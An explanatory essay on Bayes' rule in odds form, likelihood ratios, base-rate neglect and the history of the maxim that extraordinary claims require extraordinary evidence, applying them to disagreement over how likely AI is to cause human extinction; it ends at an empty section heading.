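# How strong specific evidence must be to override a low base rate, with AI extinction as the worked case

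## Odds, likelihood ratios and the gap between AI extinction estimates

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability that determines how much a piece of evidence should change a person's confidence in a claim. It applies both to everyday claims and to claims about unprecedented events, such as human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Informed people's probability estimates for such events often differ by large factors. In 2022, the organisers of a forecasting tournament asked two groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accuracy on short-term questions, and 3% among AI experts.

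The participants had four months and good incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. Past accuracy doesn't show which side is right either. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later scored the 38 questions whose answers were known and found, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk. What would a person who starts at 0.38% have to learn to arrive at 3% or higher?

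### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. In these terms Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before counting a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability after counting it. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

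Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, work through a problem about a taxi in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. When the court tests the witness under the same conditions, the witness names each colour correctly 80% of the time. The prior odds that the cab was Blue are 15 to 85. The witness would say "Blue" 80% of the time if the cab was Blue and 20% of the time if it was Green, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives posterior odds of 60 to 85, or a probability of 41%. Counting cabs gives the same answer. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue cabs Blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 Green cabs Blue, so 12 of the 29 "Blue" reports would be right.

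Most people answer 80%, which is the reliability of the witness. They ignore the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened among the cases counted (here, the share of cabs that are Blue). They do understand what a base rate is for, since almost everyone answered 15% when the experimenters left out the witness.

Ignoring the base rate produces a larger error when the prior is lower. Tversky and Kahneman also describe a question that Casscells, Schoenberger and Grayboys asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School, about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a false positive rate of 5%. Almost half said that a person who tests positive has a 95% chance of being ill. The right answer, if the test catches every real case, is about 2%, and 11 of the 60 gave it. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 20, five times that of the taxi witness's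 report, but the disease is still improbable. For anyone whose prior for AI extinction is a fraction of one per cent, the problem is closer to the disease case than to the taxi case.

### The ratios that the AI estimates require

A probability of 0.38% is odds of about 1 to 262, and 3% is odds of about 1 to 32. Moving from 0.38% to 3% therefore takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8, which is the second odds divided by the first. The table gives the ratio for other starting points and targets. Brackets show the same ratios in bits, a unit explained below.

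| Prior | To reach 3% | To reach 10% | To reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 309 (8.3 bits) | 1,111 (10.1 bits) | 9,999 (13.3 bits) |
| 0.38% | 8 (3.0 bits) | 29 (4.9 bits) | 262 (8.0 bits) |
| 3% | already there | 3.6 (1.8 bits) | 32 (5.0 bits) |

These likelihood ratios are not enormous. Two taxi witnesses who saw the accident separately would give a ratio of 16, twice the ratio needed to move from the superforecasters' median to the experts'. Four such witnesses would give a ratio of 256, enough to raise a probability of 0.38% to almost 50%. But the prior matters a good deal. Someone who starts at 1 in 10,000 needs evidence 38 times stronger to reach any given probability than someone who starts at 0.38%. Which starting point is better depends on which past cases one thinks AI resembles.

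The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is already a posterior. It reflects what they knew about AI in 2022, including arguments for danger that they had heard and found weak. A likelihood ratio of 8 would therefore have to come from evidence or arguments that were new to them or that they had weighed wrongly.

New evidence also does not close the gap if both groups read it alike. Suppose everyone agrees that an event is 8 times more probable if AI will cause extinction than if it will not. When it happens, the superforecasters go from 0.38% to 3% and the experts go from 3% to 20%, so the experts' odds are still 8 times the superforecasters'. The two sides can converge only if they disagree about what some piece of evidence is worth and then settle that disagreement, or if one side knows something the other does not. Karger and colleagues think the stalemate would be puzzling among ideal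 Bayesians, and suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views. That may well be right, but a stalemate would also follow from the arithmetic if four months of talk turned up little that either side had not already counted.

Conditional forecasts give some idea of how much a single development would change forecasters' odds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe, defined as one that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The odds rise from 1:49 to 1:9, a factor of about 5.4. These figures concern mass death, not extinction, so they do not carry over to the table. They suggest that even the difference between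 slow and rapid progress changes these experts' odds by only a single-digit factor.

### Adding up evidence in bits

Logarithms let us add evidence instead of multiplying ratios. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Even odds are 0 bits, a probability of 0.38% is about −8 bits, and the experts' 3% is about −5, so the two groups' estimates are about 3 bits apart. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, gives the example of a claim that starts at −30 bits and receives 5 bits of support, which raises it to −25, still far less likely than not.

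The practice is older than the personal computer. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a paper from the Second World War that was long secret, calls Bayes' rule the "factor principle" and adds up evidence in decibans, ten of which multiply the odds by ten. (The name honours the town of Banbury.)

A person who moves from 0.01% to 0.38% has taken in slightly more evidence (5.3 bits) than an expert would need to move from 3% to 50% (5.0 bits). This is hard to see in percentages because, to most people, 0.01% and 0.38% both look like "practically never", while 3% and 50% look very far apart.

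### What makes evidence strong

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Strong evidence gets nearly all its strength from the denominator. The numerator cannot exceed 1, so if an observation is already 50% probable under the claim, raising that to 100% only doubles the ratio. The denominator can get arbitrarily close to zero, which increases the ratio without limit. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) summarizes this as "evidence lives in the denominator" and concludes that no number of confirming cases adds anything when the observation is just as likely if the claim is false.

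Likelihood ratios with a tiny denominator are common in daily life. Xu points out in *strong evidence is common* that the prior odds that a stranger is named Mark Xu are at best one to a million, yet most people would bet on it at 20 to 1 after he introduces himself by that name. That takes a likelihood ratio of 20 million, or about 24 bits. A brief introduction can provide this much evidence only because people with other names almost never introduce themselves as Mark Xu.

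The existence of a detailed story in which machines wipe out humanity has a likelihood ratio close to 1, even if the story fits the claim of extinction perfectly, because people would write such stories whether or not AI was going to kill anyone. The common reply that AI has not destroyed humanity so far also has a ratio close to 1, because survival up to 2026 is about as probable if extinction comes in 2080 as if it never comes. To raise an estimate from 0.38% to 50%, an observation that extinction would make certain must have at most a 0.38% chance of occurring otherwise.

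That last condition is hard to check because "otherwise" covers every other explanation, including those nobody has thought of. Turing faced this problem when analysing a cipher. Three messages had the letters V and G in the 17th and 18th places, and he guessed the prior probability that a rule required this at 1 in 5,000,000. If the letters were random, the chance of finding the pair there was 1 in 676 for any one message and about 1 in 309 million for all three. That made the odds about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. He called the argument "to some extent fallacious" because it considered only the rule and pure chance. The pair might have been fixed for that one day, or VG might have stood for a common pair such as TH.

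A single rival explanation can keep a likelihood ratio modest. Suppose that, if the claim is false, there is a 1% chance that some rival explanation holds, and that the rival would produce the observation half the time. The observation then has at least a 0.5% chance of occurring if the claim is false, so the ratio cannot exceed 200, even if the observation is impossible under every other explanation. With a prior of 0.38%, a ratio of 200 still leaves the claim less likely than not.

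### Counting one source twice

A case for or against AI extinction will rest on several items of evidence. Multiplying their likelihood ratios is valid only if the items are independent both given the claim and given its negation. This means that if we already knew whether the claim was true, learning one item would not change the probability of the others.

Turing illustrates the independence condition with a man who may have died of heart failure, using figures he admits are probably wrong. One man in five dies this way, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The man died in bed (a likelihood ratio of 8/3), his father died of heart failure (12/5), and his bedroom was on the ground floor (10). Multiplying these ratios gives 64, which raises the odds to 16 to 1. But sleeping on the ground floor and dying in bed may not be independent, because an invalid is more likely to do both, whatever he dies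 of. If so, 64 is too high. The method is still in use. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes an AI forecasting system that starts from a base probability and multiplies in a ratio for each factor, also assuming independence.

The simplest way to break the condition is to count one source as two. In the taxi case, a second person might also say the cab was Blue. If she saw the accident herself and is as reliable as the first witness, their likelihood ratios multiply to 16 and the probability that the cab was Blue rises from 41% to 74%. If she is only repeating what the first witness told her, she would say "Blue" whatever the colour of the cab, so her likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 41%. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) gives an example in which radio, television and newspapers all report thousands of deaths from the Chernobyl disaster,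 but every report turns out to have come from the same source.

Treating overlapping evidence as independent would cause a large error in estimates of AI extinction risk. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, would raise an estimate from 0.38% to about 20%. If the second only restates the first, the estimate should rise only to 3%. Ten warnings from researchers who learned the same argument from the same book provide far fewer than ten times the bits of evidence in one warning, and the same is true of ten reassurances from people who read the same rebuttal.

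Most real sources are neither fully independent nor fully dependent. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) separates sources that share evidence, sources that confer, and sources that share a background or training, because each kind of link needs its own correction. People tend to miss the redundancy in shared evidence. But in some arrangements dependent sources are more informative than independent ones, so the correction can increase the weight of the evidence. The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a cruder remedy. It applies a "tempering" coefficient to the evidence because simply multiplying the evidence together over-counts observations that depend on one another.

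### Base rates and mechanism-specific evidence

Evidence about an unprecedented event is broadly either a base rate, which is how often similar events have occurred, or mechanism-specific evidence, which is about how particular causes would lead to the claimed event.

A driver about to make a long trip in an old car can use both a base rate and specific evidence. Suppose one in 200 cars of that age breaks down on such a trip. This base rate applies before anyone opens the bonnet. A mechanic then finds a badly frayed timing belt. If 20% of the cars that break down had a belt like that beforehand, and only 0.5% of the cars that arrive safely did, the belt has a likelihood ratio of 40 and raises the chance of a breakdown to about 17%. The base rate still matters, because without it the driver might have thought a breakdown was nearly certain. If the mechanic had only explained how timing belts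 snap, without looking at this one, the driver would have learned nothing about this car, because the explanation is equally true of cars that arrive safely.

People find it hard to take both the base rate and the specific evidence into account. In one version of the taxi problem, which Tversky and Kahneman take from Bar-Hillel, the witness is replaced by a report that the cab had an intercom, and people are told what share of each company's cabs have one. This evidence has the same likelihood ratio as the witness's identification, but the median answer was 48%, compared with 80% in the witness version. Bar-Hillel's explanation was that an intercom is less specific than an identification by a witness, and so does not lead people to ignore the base rate.

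For AI extinction, the base rate would come from past technologies, past species or past predictions of doom. The mechanism-specific evidence would bear on whether AI systems come to pursue aims that conflict with human survival, and whether people could stop them if they did. No one has measured how reliable either kind of evidence is, as a court might test a witness. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, observes that there is little empirical evidence for such assessments, and that experts often rely on their best guesses. A likelihood ratio for AI extinction is therefore usually a judgement, and two careful people can assign the same result ratios of 2 and 20.

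## The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence

Some critics answer predictions of AI extinction with the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In Bayesian terms, an extraordinary claim has a low prior probability, and extraordinary evidence has a high likelihood ratio. The claim becomes more likely than not only if the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against it. If those odds are 1,000 to 1, a ratio of 1,000 brings the claim to exactly 50%. Weaker evidence still counts, since a ratio of 100 would raise the claim's probability from about 0.1% to about 9%.

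On this reading, the maxim follows from Bayes' rule and leaves little to dispute. The word "extraordinary" is the problem, because the writers who made the maxim famous used it in different ways or did not define it.

### What "extraordinary" has meant

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked when a reasonable person should believe a report of a miracle. He judged how extraordinary an event was by past experience. If people have seldom observed an event, it is "marvellous", and testimony for it loses force in proportion to its rarity. If the event contradicts all experience, it is a miracle, which Hume defined as a violation of a law of nature. A healthy man's sudden death is unusual but not a miracle, because people have seen it happen, whereas a dead man's return to life would be one. Hume compared the event with the possibility that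 the witness was lying or mistaken, and resolved to "always reject the greater miracle".

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace called an event extraordinary when it belongs to a class with very few members (Deming, 2016, *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*). His example was an urn of a million balls, all white except for one black ball. Drawing the black ball is extraordinary in this sense, and a report of it needs correspondingly strong support.

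The slogan was in use long before anyone applied it to science. Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* traces versions of it through nineteenth-century religious quarrels, including an 1824 attack on Quaker women who claimed to prophesy. Believers in the paranormal used it too. A 1911 book defending spirit photography contains the sentence "Extraordinary claims demand extraordinary evidence", and its author then offers evidence.

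The American sociologist Marcello Truzzi brought the idea into modern debates about the paranormal. In a 1975 letter, he contrasted a witness who has seen two men shaking hands with one who has seen two men floating in the air. Three years later, in *On the Extraordinary*, he defined an extraordinary event as one that is unexpected given the scientific theory of the day. He distinguished this from ordinary surprise, since an adult 30 inches tall would amaze most people but contradict no theory. Many scientists found Bigfoot harder to believe in than telepathy. Truzzi thought they had the order wrong, because an unknown ape would add one species to zoology, while telepathy would force psychologists to rebuild much of their subject.

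The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the maxim its familiar wording. Mullins (2015), in *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, found Sagan's earliest printed use of it in the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977, and notes that Truzzi claimed to have coined the expression. Sagan applied it to levitation, alien visitors and the belief that razor blades stay sharp inside pyramids, but he never defined "extraordinary". He also did not use it to close off inquiry. Deming points out that Sagan thought some research on reincarnation deserved a further look and organised scientific meetings on UFOs.

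### Hume's rule and Richard Price's objection

Hume's full rule is that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened. Millican, in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, tests the rule on events that are merely improbable, where the arithmetic is easy to check.

Hume's rule works for a yes/no test. Suppose one person in a million has a genetic condition, and a test for it is wrong once in 1,000 times, whether or not the person has the condition. Among a billion people, 1,000 have the condition and 999 of them test positive, as do 999,999 of the people without it. A positive result is therefore right about once in 1,002 times. Hume's rule leads to the same conclusion, because a false result (1 in 1,000) is much more probable than the condition (1 in a million). The rule also gives the correct threshold,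 since a positive result would be more likely to be right than wrong if slightly more than one person in 1,000 had the condition. Millican credits Hume with identifying, in effect, the error of ignoring base rates.

Richard Price, the Welsh minister who published Thomas Bayes's theorem, thought Hume was wrong. He argued that the improbability of an event does not make a witness any worse at reporting it. He concluded that if a kind of testimony is wrong one time in ten, whatever it reports has a 90% probability of being true, however unlikely the event was beforehand. The genetic test is a counterexample, because it is right 99.9% of the time and yet nearly all of its positive results are false. Price treated the probability that a witness will report correctly as the probability that a particular report is correct, but the two can differ greatly. Laplace later considered an argument much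 like Price's and dismissed it as contrary to common sense.

But in some cases Price is right and Hume is wrong. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, and a newspaper prints the correct winning number 99% of the time. When it makes a mistake, it prints one of the other 999 numbers at random. You hold ticket 297 and read that 297 has won. The newspaper's chance of error is 1%, and your chance of winning was 0.1%, so under Hume's rule you should not believe the report. That conclusion is wrong. The probability that 297 won and the newspaper correctly reported it is 0.1% × 99%, or 0.099%. The probability that another ticket won, the newspaper made a mistake, and the number it printed was 297 is 99.9% × 1% × 1/999, or 0.001%. A true report is 99 times more probable than a false one, so you should be 99% confident that you have won.

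Millican also describes a draw in which neither man's formula gives the right answer. It has four outcomes, A, B, C and D, each 100 times rarer than the one before. A newspaper reports the result correctly 97% of the time and prints each of the three wrong outcomes 1% of the time. The table shows what to expect from 101,010,100 draws.

| Outcome reported | True reports | False reports | Chance that the report is true |
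|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97,000,000 | 10,101 | 99.99% |
| B | 970,000 | 1,000,101 | 49.2% |
| C | 9,700 | 1,010,001 | 0.95% |
| D | 97 | 1,010,100 | 0.0096% |

With the same error rate, the newspaper is almost certainly right when it reports A and almost certainly wrong when it reports D. This refutes Price's claim that a report is as reliable as its source, whatever event it describes. Hume's rule correctly makes rarer outcomes harder to establish, but it is too strict by a factor of three. Outcome B has a prior of about 1%, so Hume's rule would require the newspaper's total error rate to be below 1% before anyone could believe a report of B. Yet an error rate of 3% already gives such a report a nearly 50% chance of being true. The factor is three because the newspaper can be wrong in three ways, and only one of them produces a false report of B. In the lottery it can be wrong in 999 ways,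 so the rule is too strict by a factor of 999.

Millican therefore replaces the chance that the witness is wrong with the chance of that particular false report. Let *p* be the prior probability of the event, *r* the probability of the report if the event happened, and *f* the probability of the same report if it did not. The report makes the event more likely than not when

*r* / *f* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

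which is the Bayesian reading of the maxim: the likelihood ratio on the left must exceed the prior odds against the event on the right. Millican's revised rule is that *f* must be smaller than *p*. This follows from the inequality as long as the event is less probable than a failure to report it when it happens, in other words as long as *p* is less than 1 − *r*. In the lottery, *f* is 0.001% and *p* is 0.1%, so the report passes easily.

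Two events can thus have the same prior but need witnesses of very different reliability. Laplace's urn holds a million balls, one black and the rest white. If a witness who identifies colors correctly 99% of the time says the ball drawn was black, the chance that it was is about 1 in 10,000. If the balls are instead numbered from 1 to a million, and an equally reliable witness whose mistakes are random says that ball 483,112 was drawn, the report is 99% likely to be true, even though that draw was also a one-in-a-million event. Judging a report therefore requires knowing both the event's prior probability and how often people would make that report if it were false.

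Millican concedes that the revised rule is less ambitious than Hume's. Nobody can use it to dismiss a whole category of reports without investigation, because estimating *f* requires finding out how people come to make false reports of that kind.

### Why evidence is strong for names and weak for yes/no questions

Xu gives other examples of strong evidence besides a stranger's name, which has a likelihood ratio of about 20 million. A Wikipedia page that names a country's capital is extremely strong evidence about the capital, and so is a mathematics program's output about the value of an expression. He concludes that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but that such evidence may be more common than people think.

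A short reply, *Weak Evidence is Common*, partly parodies Xu's post but makes a serious point. Its author was once asked "Are you evil?" and said no. The person asking presumably learned very little, because evil people also say no. That answer has a likelihood ratio below 2, compared with Xu's 20 million. The reply ends by accepting Xu's examples but limiting how far they apply. Evidence tends to be strong when sources are mostly honest and there are thousands of possible answers, as with names and capitals, and weak when the source is likely to lie or blunder, especially if the question has only two answers.

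Someone who lies about their name can choose from many names and will almost never pick any given one, but someone who lies in answer to a yes-or-no question has only one lie available. The lottery is like the first case, and the genetic test is like the second.

"Will AI cause human extinction?" is a yes/no question, and many people who answer it have something to gain from one answer. The head of an AI company might say no, and a campaigner whose salary depends on public alarm might say yes, whatever the truth was. Neither answer alone deserves a likelihood ratio much above 1. A warning that damages the speaker's own interests is better evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can still be mistaken, and nobody has a record of being right on this question. A ratio in the hundreds would require evidence more specific than expert opinion for or against.

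### Novel claims, unpopular claims and missing priors

Deming, a geologist, believes that scientists misuse the maxim to defend orthodoxy. Because Sagan left "extraordinary" undefined, anyone can apply the word to an idea that is merely new or that most colleagues dislike. Deming wants to restrict it to claims that a mass of evidence directly contradicts. By that standard, the claim that a released stone will hang in the air is extraordinary, because people have watched countless stones fall. The claim that someone could build a heavier-than-air flying machine was not extraordinary even before anyone had built one, because the fall of a stone, which has no wings or engine, is not evidence about aeroplanes.

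This is a sound objection to one kind of misuse. A claim can be novel without having a low prior, and its unpopularity matters only insofar as the people who reject it know something relevant. But Deming's own rule is faulty. He reads Hume as requiring a million and one observations of floating lead to outweigh a million observations of falling lead, whereas Bayes' rule does not weigh evidence by counting observations. A few well-controlled demonstrations could outweigh the million if fraud and error were sufficiently improbable, because all the earlier pieces of lead might have fallen for a reason that did not apply to the lead in the demonstrations.

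He also wrongly requires the contrary cases to be identical to the new one in every respect. He says of cold fusion (the claim that nuclear fusion can produce heat at around room temperature) that if an experimenter changes even one parameter, earlier failures no longer count. On that standard almost no claim would be extraordinary, because no two experiments are identical. If a perpetual motion machine had failed a hundred times, its inventor could repaint it and those failures would no longer count. Past failures should count in proportion to how closely they resemble the new attempt, though that resemblance is hard to judge.

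Deming's main example is the Younger Dryas, a sharp return to cold conditions that began about 12,900 years ago. In 2007 a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid had caused it by striking North America, citing sediments of that age that contain glass and carbon spherules, extra iridium and the remains of widespread fires. Critics replied in 2008 that this was an extraordinary claim and needed extraordinary evidence, and Deming objected that the evidence was already substantial. The dispute continued after his article. Vance Holliday and colleagues published a long review, *Comprehensive refutation of the Younger Dryas Impact Hypothesis*, in 2023, and supporters of the impact hypothesis published a rebuttal in 2024. Much of the argument concerns how well the layers are dated and whether such spherules also form without an impact. The second question concerns the denominator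 of the likelihood ratio, and calling the hypothesis extraordinary does not help answer it.

The maxim is also easy to misapply when deciding whether a claim should be heard at all. In *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?*, a published debate, Shiffrin, Matzke and colleagues (2021) discuss experiments in which honeybees appeared to add and subtract one. Shiffrin thinks the maxim governs whether scientists finally accept a claim, and would let journals publish unlikely results fairly freely so that others can test them. Wagenmakers replies that many such results will turn out to be false, and that false results in the literature make it hard to see which ones are worth following up. Reactions to the bee experiments also show how much a prior depends on what a person knows. Shiffrin, who does not work on animal cognition, at first found the claim unlikely. Crystal, who knew of many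 earlier studies in which bees had responded to number, thought readers should judge the claim against that record.

Anyone who calls a claim extraordinary is saying that its prior is low, and can fairly be asked how low and why. Without a number, a sceptic can reject any evidence as insufficient, and a believer cannot know how much would be enough. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, agree that the maxim needs criteria for what is extraordinary and what evidence would match it. They also reject purely personal priors, since a believer in UFOs could then declare alien visits probable and have nothing left to prove. They propose taking priors from the agreement of relevant experts and never setting them at 0 or 1, because no evidence could then change them.

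This works well for UFOs but badly for AI extinction, where experts disagree. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' median, and it isn't obvious which group had the relevant expertise. Pigliucci and Boudry suggest that where experts are silent, the burden may fall on whoever makes the new claim. But they warn against assigning it to whoever makes the "positive" claim, because a positive claim can easily be reworded as a negative one. Novelty doesn't settle who bears the burden here either, because "AI will kill everyone" and "humanity will share the planet with machines more intelligent than itself and come to no lasting harm" both sound new.

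### The Indian prince who did not believe in ice

Hume gave the best-known example of a low prior based on the wrong experience. An Indian prince was told that water turns solid in cold countries, and refused to believe it. Hume thought the prince had reasoned correctly. All the water he had ever seen was liquid, and cooling water stays fully liquid until it suddenly freezes, rather than hardening gradually. A sensible person would therefore want what Hume called "pretty strong testimony". In a footnote, though, Hume denied that ice would be a miracle to the prince, because people in Sumatra have never seen water in Muscovy in winter and so cannot be sure what happens to it there.

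The footnote contains a significant concession. Suppose the prince had observed liquid water on 10,000 warm days. Each observation was practically certain whether or not water freezes in Russia, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying 10,000 of them still gives 1. The observations were excellent evidence about water in India but no evidence about water in a Russian winter.

The mistake leads the prince to dismiss later evidence. Suppose a traveller describes ice to him, and such a report is 50 times more probable if ice exists than if it does not. If the prince counts his warm days as trials and sets his prior at 1 in 10,000, the report raises it to 0.5%, and he remains sure that the traveller is lying. If he recognises that he knows little about cold places and starts at 1 in 10, the same report raises it to 85%. The results differ only because of the prior, since he gives the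 report the same weight and calculates correctly in both cases.

Millican finds a similar fault in Hume's argument about miracles. Hume argued from the fact that the dead have always stayed dead. A Christian accepts this as the rule and relies on it, since the resurrection would prove nothing if people often came back to life. Hume and the Christian disagree about whether God suspended the rule once, and counting ordinary deaths does not address that. Millican also rejects miracles, but his reason concerns the alleged cause. He sees no good evidence that any supernatural agent has ever intervened in anything.

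People who fear AI extinction are in a position like the Christian's. They agree that no technology has yet killed everyone, but they expect machines that can outwit people to be a new kind of cause. On their view, the record of earlier inventions is as poor a guide to AI as the prince's warm days were to the cold. They may be right, but the claim is easy to make. The prince would have had better grounds for doubt if a dozen earlier travellers had each described some marvel of the cold and he had found that all of them were lying. Likewise, failed predictions by forecasters who also called earlier technologies unprecedented would be more relevant evidence than the survival of the species.

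### Whether AI extinction is an extraordinary claim

The philosopher David Thorstad, a prominent critic of work on existential risk, applies the maxim to AI. In an interview with Pierson and Gibert, *#18 David Thorstad*, he says that by "extraordinary" he means implausible, and when asked why a claim is implausible, he concedes that "we're mostly back to priors". He gives reasons for his own priors. Many species last for millions of years, and he can name only one mammal that disease is known to have wiped out, a rat on a single island. Researchers have also studied asteroids, climate change and nuclear war and found that none is likely to kill everyone. He says there is hardly any evidence for the remaining dangers, such as future AI, and he compares the people who warn of them to the boy who cried wolf.

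Thorstad was responding in part to Toby Ord, who put the chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century at 1 in 6. Ord's figure covers all causes and includes any permanent destruction of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Thorstad is reluctant to give a number but would put the chance a couple of orders of magnitude lower, which his interviewers take as 1 in 600. Moving from 1 in 600 to 1 in 6 requires a likelihood ratio of 120. That is a tiny fraction of the ratio a stranger provides by stating a name, so the amount of evidence Thorstad requires is not unreasonable. But it is difficult to find evidence about AI that would be 120 times less probable if AI is safe than if it is not.

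Thorstad's interviewers object that many true predictions would once have sounded absurd. A person in 1750 who foresaw moon landings and the end of smallpox could not have offered much evidence. They grant that there would have been thousands of extraordinary false predictions for each true one, but suggest that the haystack may still be worth searching for the needle. Thorstad replies that this depends on how likely the searchers are to recognise a needle and how likely they are to mistake hay for one. These two probabilities are the numerator and denominator of a likelihood ratio. Thorstad thinks the second is high for people who worry about AI, and he mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky as an example. By Thorstad's account, Yudkowsky once expected self-replicating nanobots to destroy humanity and wanted to build superintelligence to prevent it, but now expects superintelligence to destroy humanity.

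That record is a fair reason to give less weight to Yudkowsky's testimony, but a weaker reason to give less weight to the arguments, which other people can check. The appeal to asteroids and nuclear war is weaker still. Astronomers lowered their estimate of asteroid risk by finding and tracking asteroids, and nothing they saw bears on how an intelligent machine would behave. Lowering one estimate is a reason to lower another only if the same faulty reasoning produced both. His interviewers make the related point that if the well-understood dangers are small, whatever risk exists must lie mostly in the poorly understood ones. Thorstad accepts this, but adds that the estimate of total risk should fall as well.

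The opposite reply is that the claim is not extraordinary and so needs no special evidence. The essay *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* derives this from five premises it treats as axioms: AI keeps improving, greater intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to align AI with human values, AI will compete with people for finite resources, and nobody can stop an AI more intelligent than they are. It concludes that the belief in safe AI is the extreme one.

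Readers of the essay made two good objections. The first is that everyone who believes a conclusion thinks it follows naturally from the facts, so by that standard no claim would ever be extraordinary to the person making it. The second is that the premises are far from obvious. AI's continued improvement does not imply that it will soon surpass people, and companies can sell only AI that does roughly what its users want, which gives them a reason to work on control. Another weakness is that the essay starts by defending the claim that AI could be harmful, which hardly anyone denies, but ends by claiming that AI will probably ruin humanity. Thorstad criticizes the same shift in arguments about pandemics. He credits people who warned before 2020 that a pandemic was coming, but says their more distinctive claim was that a pandemic might end humanity, and COVID did not support that claim.

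Whether AI extinction is an extraordinary claim depends on whose definition is used. It looks extraordinary by Hume's standard of past experience, since no one has seen a technology wipe out its makers, though his footnote on ice weakens that conclusion. Laplace's standard can't be applied until someone chooses which class of events to count. By Truzzi's standard the claim is much less extraordinary than telepathy, because no established theory in physics, biology or computer science rules out machines more capable than people, or implies that such machines would be friendly.

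The calculation depends on a claim's prior probability, not on whether the claim is called extraordinary. Two people with very different priors may each accuse the other of ignoring the evidence, even though they agree on exactly how strong it is.

### How probable a danger must be before people act

The maxim concerns what to believe. What to do is a separate question, because even a very unlikely danger may justify precautions. Pigliucci and Boudry distinguish the evidential burden of proof, which depends on how probable a claim is, from the prudential burden, which also depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Fire services accept many false alarms from smoke detectors because missing a fire is much worse. Criminal courts do the opposite, letting some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones.

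In the simplest case, a precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than the probability of the disaster multiplied by the loss the disaster would cause and by the share of the risk the precaution removes. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost and the precaution removes all the risk, the threshold is a probability of 0.1%. If it removes a tenth of the risk, the threshold is 1%. Someone who starts at 1 in 10,000 would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 to reach 0.1%, and about 10,000 to reach 50%. People who find AI extinction very unlikely can therefore still favour spending money to prevent it.

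The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that public discussion of AI neglects this principle. He criticizes an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering. He says that the worse a possible outcome is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk nearer 1 in 100. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI.

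The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times that limit, but the aviation figure is a poor guide to how much a society should give up to avoid a risk. Airlines reached it through decades of improvement after accidents that did not threaten humanity's survival, and early passengers accepted much greater risks because they wanted to fly. Huw Price is more persuasive when he talks about taking a risk seriously, which may mean no more than paying competent people to study it. Halting a technology means giving up far more, including the cures and wealth it might have brought, so it takes a higher probability of disaster to justify a halt.

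Huw Price also considers the "Pascal's mugging" objection that if tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are large enough, anyone can demand anything by inventing a terrible enough threat. He answers that the probabilities experts claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true even of the superforecasters' median. His answer would not persuade someone who thinks the real figure is one in a billion, and the argument with them has to return to the evidence. High stakes lower the probability at which it makes sense to act, but they do not make the disaster more probable. Pigliucci and Boudry make a similar point about the fear that mobile phones cause cancer. People who consider only the harm from missing a danger, and not how plausible the danger was to begin with, can end up with policies that paralyse everything.

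Acting on a false alarm also takes resources away from other uses. Thorstad asks his interviewers to imagine a rich foundation that locks its granary during the Depression, while people outside are hungry, to help future generations, though it can't say how. Money spent on preventing AI extinction could have bought malaria treatment, and he thinks the case for spending it on AI fails once one uses a realistic probability. Someone who accepts Huw Price's principle can still agree with Thorstad if they also think the available precautions would remove very little of the risk.

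## How the choice of reference class sets the prior for AI extinction

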